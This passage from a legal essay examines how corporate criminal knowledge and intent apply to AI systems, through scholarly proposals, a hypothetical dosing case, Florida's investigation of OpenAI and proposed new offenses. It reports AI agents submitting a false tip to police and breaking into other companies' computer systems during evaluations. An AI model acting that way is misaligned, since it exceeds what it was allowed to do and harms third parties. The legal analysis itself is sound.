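A company's knowledge matters only if the company has also done something. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) therefore addresses when an algorithm's acts should count as the company's. Courts treat an employee's acts as the company's for two reasons. The company controls its employees, so liability encourages it to prevent harm, and it profits from their work, so it should in fairness bear the costs. Diamantis argues that both reasons apply equally to algorithms, and that an algorithm's conduct should count as the company's when the company has substantial control over the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. Evidence of control includes the power to design the software, change it, override its decisions or shut it down.

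He requires both conditions because either alone would reach too far. A social media company controls its platform, but should not automatically be liable for every user who misuses it. People who use a search engine benefit from it. Diamantis cites one estimate that the average user values internet search at $17,500, while estimates of what Google earns from each user range from about $10 to $359. But it would make no sense to hold users liable when the search engine breaks the law.

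In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Arizona, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. Uber had designed, monitored and modified the system, could override or stop it, and stood to profit from it. Under Diamantis's test, Uber therefore killed her, but prosecutors would still have needed to prove a guilty mental state.

Diamantis also uses this point to answer the objection that the test would make companies liable for too much. The test covers only acts, so a company that was not at fault would usually escape liability. This answers the objection but does not solve the problem of the unread log. Critics can also object that "substantial" is vague and that disputes over control will be expensive. Diamantis concedes the cost, but thinks companies would evade any fixed threshold by formally dividing up their powers over an algorithm.

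In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis went further and proposed that a company should be liable for an algorithm that meets these two conditions as if it were a human employee. A court could then pool the algorithm's knowledge with that of the company's employees, but it would still need to decide which of the algorithm's stored, retrievable or understood information was comparable to an employee's knowledge. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), however, Diamantis concluded that most available models for holding one party liable for an algorithm's harms failed his criteria.

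### Perrier's measure

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to replace these judgments with a number. He defines a company's knowledge by how quickly and reliably it can establish a fact. The company might use a procedure that searches its files, has a language model write an answer from the results and then checks the answer. The score for that procedure is

score = (1 + T/τ\*)⁻¹ × (1 − ε)

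Here T is the expected amount of a resource, usually time, that the procedure uses, and τ\* is a reference time that depends on the context. The total error rate, ε, combines the chances that the search, the writing and the check go wrong. If these errors are independent, the chance that none occurs is the product of the three success rates.

Suppose the trucking company can find out in 10 minutes whether a truck's brakes are failing, and the reference time is 60 minutes. The search fails 5% of the time, the language model 2% and the check 1%. The chance of no error is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.92. The time factor is 1 ÷ (1 + 10/60), or about 0.86. Their product, the score, is about 0.79. The company's score for a fact is the highest score among its available procedures, and the company "knows" the fact if that score reaches a threshold that varies with the stakes. If 0.79 is its highest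 score, the company knows about the brakes at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.9.

The result depends heavily on the reference time. With a reference time of 60 minutes, even a perfect 10-minute procedure scores only 0.86, so at a threshold of 0.9 the company could never count as knowing anything through such a procedure. If a court chose a day instead, the original procedure would score about 0.92 and the company would count as knowing, even though the trucks, the software and the staff were the same. Perrier suggests that regulatory guidance and enforcement practice could help to set thresholds, but he has no settled method for choosing the threshold or the reference time.

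He then uses the score to distinguish mental states that the law already recognizes:

| Mental state | What the company did | Perrier's example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Ran a procedure that scores above a high threshold | An energy company checks each day whether its trading bids track a competitor's |
| Constructive knowledge | Could have run a procedure that scores well enough, but did not | An employer never audits its résumé-screening tool for bias |
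| Willful blindness | Deliberately avoided a check that was nearly free or nearly certain | A manager forbids new searches for sanctions evasion until the next audit |
| Recklessness | Relied on a procedure despite evidence that it was unreliable | A car company tests a vision system only on sunny-weather data, sees high error rates in simulated winter conditions and uses it in snow |

For constructive knowledge, Perrier's approach improves on vaguely asking what a company should have known, because it makes explicit the resources a search requires and how reliable the search is. A board that could have found a fact in seconds has a worse excuse for not knowing it than one that would have needed a month in the archives. Records of searches and tests would also give a court evidence to examine.

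The measure works less well for actual knowledge, because it rates the procedure and not the truth of the answer. Perrier describes a medical-device maker that continuously tests the claim that one of its devices fails less than 0.05% of the time. One day the test finds a failure rate of 0.1%. Perrier says the resulting low score means that the claim of safety is false, so the company now has actual knowledge of a possible defect. But the score depends only on the procedure's cost and error rate, and neither changed that day. The company knows about the defect because a reliable test found it, but the formula leaves out the test's result. As written, a fast, reliable test could give the company a high score for both "the device is safe" and "the device is unsafe". Perrier could repair this by scoring the procedure first and then looking at its answer.

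Even then, a low error rate does not make a particular warning likely to be true. Suppose one design in a thousand is defective, and a test gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. The test will flag about eleven of every thousand designs, and only one of those will be defective. A company that received a warning would have good reason to investigate but would not yet know of a defect. Perrier also wants companies to check that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. That check could expose the problem, but it is not part of the score.

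His own simulation shows how odd the results can be. Using a collection of 62 documents, he compared a company that used keyword search with one that used AI search and a language model. In one task the keyword search made no errors but took 5.9 seconds and scored 0.63, below the threshold of 0.7. The AI search took about two seconds and scored 0.83. Taken literally, this means the first company did not know what was in the documents, even though it had found the right ones in six seconds. The scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds, which might suit a trading system but is too short for a legal department.

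The formula may also reward companies for testing less. To establish actual knowledge, Perrier uses a cautious upper estimate of the error rate. Under one method he suggests for calculating it, at 95% confidence, a procedure that fails 1% of 1,000 test questions counts as failing up to about 5% of the time. If it fails 1% of only 100 questions, the figure is about 13%. A company that tests its warning system less therefore scores lower and can more easily deny that it knew what the system reported. Perrier answers that using a high-stakes system without proper testing may itself be reckless. That is fair, but recklessness is not enough under a statute that requires actual knowledge. The formula is also stricter than criminal law, which, as Diamantis explains, generally treats a true belief as knowledge, however weak the grounds. If a crude alarm leads a manager to believe the brakes are bad,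 and they are, the manager knows it, even if the alarm is often wrong.

The word "available" is also ambiguous. In one of Perrier's examples of constructive knowledge, a bank kept an old system for detecting money laundering while its competitors adopted better ones, even though it had the data and staff to build a better one itself. If courts count only systems that a company already has, the company can stay ignorant by refusing to buy new ones. If they count every system it could have built, they are judging its investment decisions, and Perrier's score becomes a more precise version of Diamantis's comparison with similar companies.

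### Using the system as evidence about people

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) attribute a guilty mind only to human beings. Their premise is that an AI system is property under current law and can neither commit a crime nor be sued. But when a system makes its own plans, those plans can come between a person's instructions and the resulting harm. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a comprehensive report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's instruction was lawful and very general, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool.

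Mukherjee and Chang would have a court examine the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, which does not require treating the software as a person. The system's goals are evidence of intent, its predictions are evidence of foresight, and its safeguards are evidence of the care those people took. In the copying example, a court might find that someone set the agent to collect as much data as possible, that the agent predicted some websites would forbid copying, and that nobody built in a way to make it stop. Mukherjee and Chang also propose a diagram for tracing fault across several firms.

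But a system's goals and predictions may not match anyone's. Software trained by trial and error can pursue aims its designers never wanted, and a prediction in a log does not show that a person foresaw anything. Mukherjee and Chang can reply that these features are only proxies. People chose the rewards that shaped the system, so its behavior can help a court work out what they chose and why. How far a court should accept this reply depends on the feature. A missing safeguard usually reflects a human choice, because somebody decided whether to install it. A prediction can be traced to a person only if someone read it or arranged for nobody to read it.

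*Bank of New England* gives prosecutors no authority to combine an AI system's goal with what employees knew and call the result the company's purpose, because the jury instruction in that case pooled only knowledge. Prosecutors would have to use the goal as evidence that some person shared it, or rely on a different theory of corporate intent.

### Warnings in a log and facts in training data

All three proposals need to distinguish a warning that a system has logged from a fact that appeared in its training data. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, and the models retain some of that information in billions of numerical settings that nobody can read like a file. A model trained on medical journals may be able to describe thousands of dangerous drug interactions. If everything in the training data counted as the developer's knowledge, the law would treat the developer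 as knowing almost everything, including many claims that contradict each other.

A logged warning is different because the system has already applied the information to something the company is doing. "The brakes on this truck will probably fail" concerns a particular vehicle at a particular time, and the system understands it in the functional sense. A passage about brake wear in an engineering textbook concerns no particular vehicle and is at best retrievable. This distinction fits well with Diamantis's parity principle, under which a company would be responsible for information its system used in an employee's role. A human mechanic who had read the textbook would not know from that alone that this truck was unsafe.

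Under Perrier's measure, a company scores highly on a fact about a drug if its model can answer a question about it in two seconds with few errors, whether or not anyone had a reason to ask. Perrier limits the measure to legally relevant facts, but relevance is often clear only after an accident. His formula counts the effort of answering a question but not the effort of thinking to ask it. In his most convincing examples, someone has already thought of the question. A regulator has warned a bank about certain transactions, or a data scientist has noticed a possible side effect in a drug trial and her manager has told her not to look further. Courts could require a warning or suspicion of this kind before they treat retrievable information as something the company should have known.

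Even a logged warning should not always count as company knowledge. If a system issues ten thousand warnings a day and nearly all are false, its operator learns little more from them than from the raw data. A court would need to consider how often similar warnings had been right, how serious the danger was, and whether the company had a workable way to sort the warnings.

Any rule that counts logs as knowledge gives companies a reason to keep fewer logs. Diamantis noticed the same problem with human audits, which help a company prevent crime but can also produce the knowledge that makes it guilty. Perrier would treat disabling a search index known to contain incriminating data as evidence of willful blindness, but that would not cover a company that never installed monitoring and suspected nothing. Mukherjee and Chang's approach handles that case better because it treats a missing safeguard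 as evidence of how much care the company took, although carelessness alone would not prove that the company knew.

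## Applying the doctrine to AI developers and their customers

No American court appears to have applied the collective knowledge doctrine to information held only in an AI system, so this section uses an invented case to show how it would work. A developer sells a language model that answers doctors' questions about drugs. One of the developer's engineers finds in testing that the model often recommends dangerously high doses for small children. A sales manager, who has never heard of the problem, knows that a children's hospital uses the model. Monitoring software logs each answer that exceeds the published dose limits for a child's age. Over two months it logs forty dangerous answers to the hospital's doctors. Nobody opens the log, and a child dies of an overdose.

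Suppose also that two invented statutes apply. One makes it a crime to knowingly supply a medical tool that endangers a customer's patients. The other makes it a crime to know that a tool has given dangerous advice and not report it.

| Approach | Did the developer know the model endangered the hospital's patients? | Did it know the model had given the hospital dangerous advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | No, because no employee had both facts | No |
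| The 1987 rule | Yes, if jurors find that the two employees' facts amount to that knowledge | No, because no employee knew of the forty answers |
| The Massachusetts test | Yes, if the crime is a modern statutory one that requires only knowledge | No |
| *SAIC* | Not by pooling, if the statute's definition of knowledge includes reckless disregard | No |
| Machine-held information counts | Yes, possibly from the log alone | Probably yes |

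The 1987 rule works well on the first charge because anyone told both that the model is dangerous for children and that a children's hospital uses it would see the problem. Jurors would not have to attribute a difficult inference to the company. If the statute also required willfulness, they would need separate evidence of flagrant indifference, such as evidence that the company routinely filed engineers' safety findings where nobody acted on them.

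A prosecutor would probably start with the engineer, though. If the engineer knew that hospitals bought the model, she may well have realized that some of them treated children, and her knowledge alone might be enough. Pooling knowledge matters only if she had reason to think otherwise, for example if she believed the company sold the model only to clinics for adults.

A manslaughter charge would be harder to prove because, under *Life Care*, prosecutors would have to show that at least one employee was reckless, and neither the engineer nor the sales manager saw the whole risk. If the developer had billed a federal hospital while certifying the model as safe for children, *SAIC* would bar the government from pooling employees' knowledge under the False Claims Act. The government could still argue that the company was reckless because it had no channel between its testers and its sales staff.

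The second charge depends on the log, and existing cases do not help much because even in *Martins Maintenance*, managers already knew about the irregular time records. Here the software had identified particular errors at a particular hospital, doing a job that a human reviewer would otherwise have done, so Diamantis's parity argument applies fully. The outcome should still depend on whether the log was accurate.

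### When the facts are in two companies

Now suppose the hospital bought access through a reseller, and nobody at the developer knew it was a customer. The engineer still knows the model is dangerous for children. The hospital's head pharmacist knows that doctors there use it for children. The doctrine combines only what the employees of one company know, so under it neither company knows that doctors are using a dangerous tool on children.

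The First Circuit's reasoning does not justify extending the doctrine to combine the knowledge of separate companies. A company that divides work among its employees chose that division and can combine what they know. Two companies dealing at arm's length have no shared files and often have good reasons, such as patient privacy, to keep information from each other.

Agency law might let a court attribute one company's knowledge to another, because it generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows about matters within the agent's duties. A software supplier is not usually its customer's agent. But Mukherjee and Chang describe a 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* that let job applicants' discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells hiring software, had acted as an agent of employers who delegated screening to it. That ruling concerned liability for discrimination,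 not knowledge. If a court extended the ruling to the dosing case, the court might treat the hospital as knowing what the engineer knew, but the developer would still not know what the pharmacist knew. The doctrine would then apply to the hospital, which was in a worse position than the developer to test the model.

Mukherjee and Chang designed their Operational Agency Graph for harms that involve several firms. Each person, company and AI system is a point on the graph, and arrows show who influenced whom. A court labels each arrow with what happened, such as a design choice or a user's instruction, and weights it as heavy, moderate or light based on the evidence of intent, foresight and care. The court then follows the heavy arrows back to people and companies.

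In the dosing case, the arrow from the developer to the model would be heavy, because the developer had found the danger in its own testing and released the model without blocking such answers. The weight of the hospital's arrow would depend on whether it had tested the model or had pharmacists check the doses. Mukherjee and Chang analyze a real housing case the same way. Rental applicants alleged that SafeRent's tenant-screening score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people, particularly those with housing vouchers. On the graph, SafeRent is responsible for designing the score and the landlord for choosing to use it. The court refused to dismiss the fair-housing claims against the landlord, holding that landlords cannot outsource their duties to a vendor.

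The housing case is easier than the dosing case because the Fair Housing Act can make a practice unlawful because of its effects, regardless of what anyone knew or intended. The graph is useful for dividing that kind of responsibility or comparing two firms' negligence, but it does not fill the gap in knowledge. Each company has its own point, with its own employees' collective knowledge as evidence, and the method does not combine what two companies know. A heavy arrow can reflect carelessness as much as foresight, so it does not prove that anyone knew anything. Notice would close the gap, and a single email from the pharmacist to the developer might be enough.

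### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

The closest real test so far is a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, which killed two people and injured several others. Prosecutors opened it after reviewing the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), his office relied on a state law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it.

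His office subpoenaed three groups of records:

- OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats to others or themselves, and on cooperating with police and reporting possible crimes, from March 2024 to April 2026, with the dates of any changes.
- Charts of the company's senior managers and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT, for three dates ending with the day of the shooting.
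- The company's public statements and other published media about the shooting.

The policies could show what OpenAI thought its staff should do about threats, and the charts could help prosecutors find the people responsible. Either could support an ordinary case based on one employee's knowledge or a case based on collective knowledge. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, think the state is looking for evidence like that presented in a recent New Mexico civil case, where jurors heard that Meta had received repeated warnings about harm to children and kept the design choices that contributed to it. But if an OpenAI manager received similar warnings, prosecutors could rely on what that manager knew and would have little need to pool the knowledge of several employees.

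The theory of aiding and abetting is a bigger obstacle. Ramsden and Loring suggest that consciously ignoring clear risks could be enough for criminal liability. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* sets a higher bar for accomplices, who must act with the purpose of helping the crime succeed. It contrasts two federal prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators, and several executives were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. A chatbot partly resembles each case, since its answers can be as specific as Backpage's coaching, but the company offers everyone the same product, as FedEx did.

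Florida's standard jury instruction also requires a conscious intent that the crime be done. Prosecutors cannot establish that intent by pooling employees' knowledge under the collective knowledge doctrine. The doctrine would not even establish knowledge of the gunman's plans if they appeared only in stored conversations that no employee had read. OpenAI made a related argument in a civil suit over the shooting, telling a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

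No criminal charges against OpenAI were public by early December 2026. Florida's separate civil suit, filed in June and announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, alleges that OpenAI ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. In late September, the state asked the court in that case to stop OpenAI's development work, according to WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026).

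Uthmeier also proposed a new law in September, while the criminal investigation was still under way, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Companies with "practical control" over an AI system's design, training, deployment or safety settings could face criminal penalties if the system took part in a crime. This resembles the control half of Diamantis's test. Uthmeier's office had not released the full text, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), so it is unclear whether prosecutors would still have to prove a guilty state of mind.

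### When a company knows what its logs hold

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it called the impact minimal. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The episode raises a question of timing that could decide a criminal case, though it is not itself evidence of a crime.

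Under the 1987 rule, Anthropic knew about the tip only when an employee did. If its systems recorded the submission as it happened, a rule that counted everything stored would date the company's knowledge to July. Under a rule that counted only what software had interpreted, the date would depend on whether a monitor had flagged the submission. Knowledge is hardest to date under a rule that counts retrievable information, because someone who searched for submissions to police websites might have found this one in minutes but would first have needed a reason to search.

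Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, gives a similar example in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). He notes that when Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs, it found three intrusions it had not previously noticed. It would be odd to say that the company had known about them all along, since the point of the review was to find out. The better rule would date knowledge of a logged event from when someone read the entry, or from when a reliable warning had gone unread for so long that a competent company would have read it. The second half of this rule describes constructive knowledge, and courts should call it that when a statute requires actual knowledge.

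Such a rule is also open to the objection that it penalizes firms that monitor closely. Suppose the developer in the dosing case has a rival that sells an equally dangerous model but never installed monitoring software. The developer has a log of forty dangerous answers and could face prosecution for not reporting them, while the rival can truthfully say that it knew of none. The developer's lawyer might therefore advise it to switch off its monitor.

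Willful blindness would cover a developer that took that advice because it suspected trouble, but not the rival, which never suspected anything. Mukherjee and Chang try to extend the idea by arguing that developers have constructive knowledge of risks their own systems flag, and that this supports a claim of willful blindness to those warnings. But a warning that nobody has read cannot make anyone suspicious. They also argue that a developer's duty to monitor its system's predictions and act on them should grow with the system's predictive power, which would create the most legal risk for developers with the best monitors. They reply that careful records also protect developers by supporting a defense and lowering insurance premiums. That is a good answer to a negligence claim, but taking care is not a defense to a crime that requires knowledge.

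Reporting laws help in a different way, by requiring some companies to look for safety problems or at least plan for them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with annual revenue over $500 million 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

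These laws do not resolve most of the objection. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so parties could still dispute whether a developer has discovered an incident recorded only in logs nobody has read. The state's definition of a critical safety incident centers on catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model, and would probably not cover bad dosing advice. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena that the new state laws arguably did not require developers to report even the July incident that prompted his essay.

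Legislatures could go further and require monitoring, so that the rival would have to keep a log too. Ramsden and Loring point out that courts are wary of duties that would require pervasive monitoring of lawful speech. That concern is serious when monitoring means reading people's conversations with a chatbot, but much smaller when it means checking a medical tool's doses against a published table. For tools like that, a duty to monitor and a reasonable time to read the warnings would together remove most of the rival's advantage.

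### Offenses that avoid the search for knowledge

Slabe proposes an offense that would not require proof of knowledge. He wrote after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into other companies' computer systems in July 2026. He modeled his proposal on the British offense of failing to prevent fraud, under which a large organization is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organization proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. Under Slabe's version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

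In the dosing case, the prosecution would not need to combine the engineer's knowledge with the sales manager's. It would prove that the model's advice caused the child's death, and the developer would have to explain why nobody acted on the engineer's finding or read the log. It would make no difference if the only person who knew that children were at risk worked for the hospital. The offense also reverses the incentive to avoid monitoring, since logs that a company kept and acted on would be its best evidence for the defense. But Slabe's definition covers only a company that both developed and deployed the system, so it would exclude a hospital that bought a model and used it carelessly.

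Slabe prefers this offense to Diamantis's approach partly because the quality of a company's safeguards is irrelevant under respondeat superior, and partly because inferring a mental state from an algorithm's pattern of behavior may be difficult and expensive. He acknowledges that his proposed offense amounts to negligence with the burden of proof reversed. Critics of pooling say it punishes negligence as though it were knowledge, whereas Slabe's offense would openly punish negligence. But a careful company with poor records could be convicted because it could not prove its care. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses, yet reversing the burden creates some of the same risk. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) accepts more of that risk, proposing strict liability offenses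 for developers over public harm and systemic risks, alongside corporate governance offenses.

Australian law offers an alternative that keeps the requirement of a guilty state of mind but lets courts look for it in the company's systems. The federal criminal code lets prosecutors prove corporate fault through a culture that encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking. The law professor Elise Bant goes further in *Culpable Corporate Minds* (2021), arguing that a company's systems of conduct, policies and practices reveal what it intends and knows. She calls this systems intentionality. In 2024 Australia's High Court upheld a finding that a college had acted unconscionably after it removed two enrollment checks that had protected unsuitable students from large debts. Some of the judges drew on Bant's model. That was a civil case, but the reasoning suits automated businesses, because a court can examine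 how a system works without finding an employee who understood all of it.

Under systems intentionality, the main evidence in the dosing case would be the developer's process for handling safety findings. If the process sent the sales team every finding except those that might lose the developer a customer, a court could reasonably infer that the developer meant to keep selling dangerous tools. That inference would be much weaker if findings sat in a queue that nobody had been assigned to read. A model's learned behavior is weaker evidence still, since the developer did not choose it the way the college chose its enrollment process. Bant's approach can give weight to a company's decision to keep using a system after its effects have become apparent, but in the dosing case the effects were apparent only in a log that nobody had read. A court would then have to decide whether the developer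 knew what was in the log, a question it could leave undecided under Slabe's offense.
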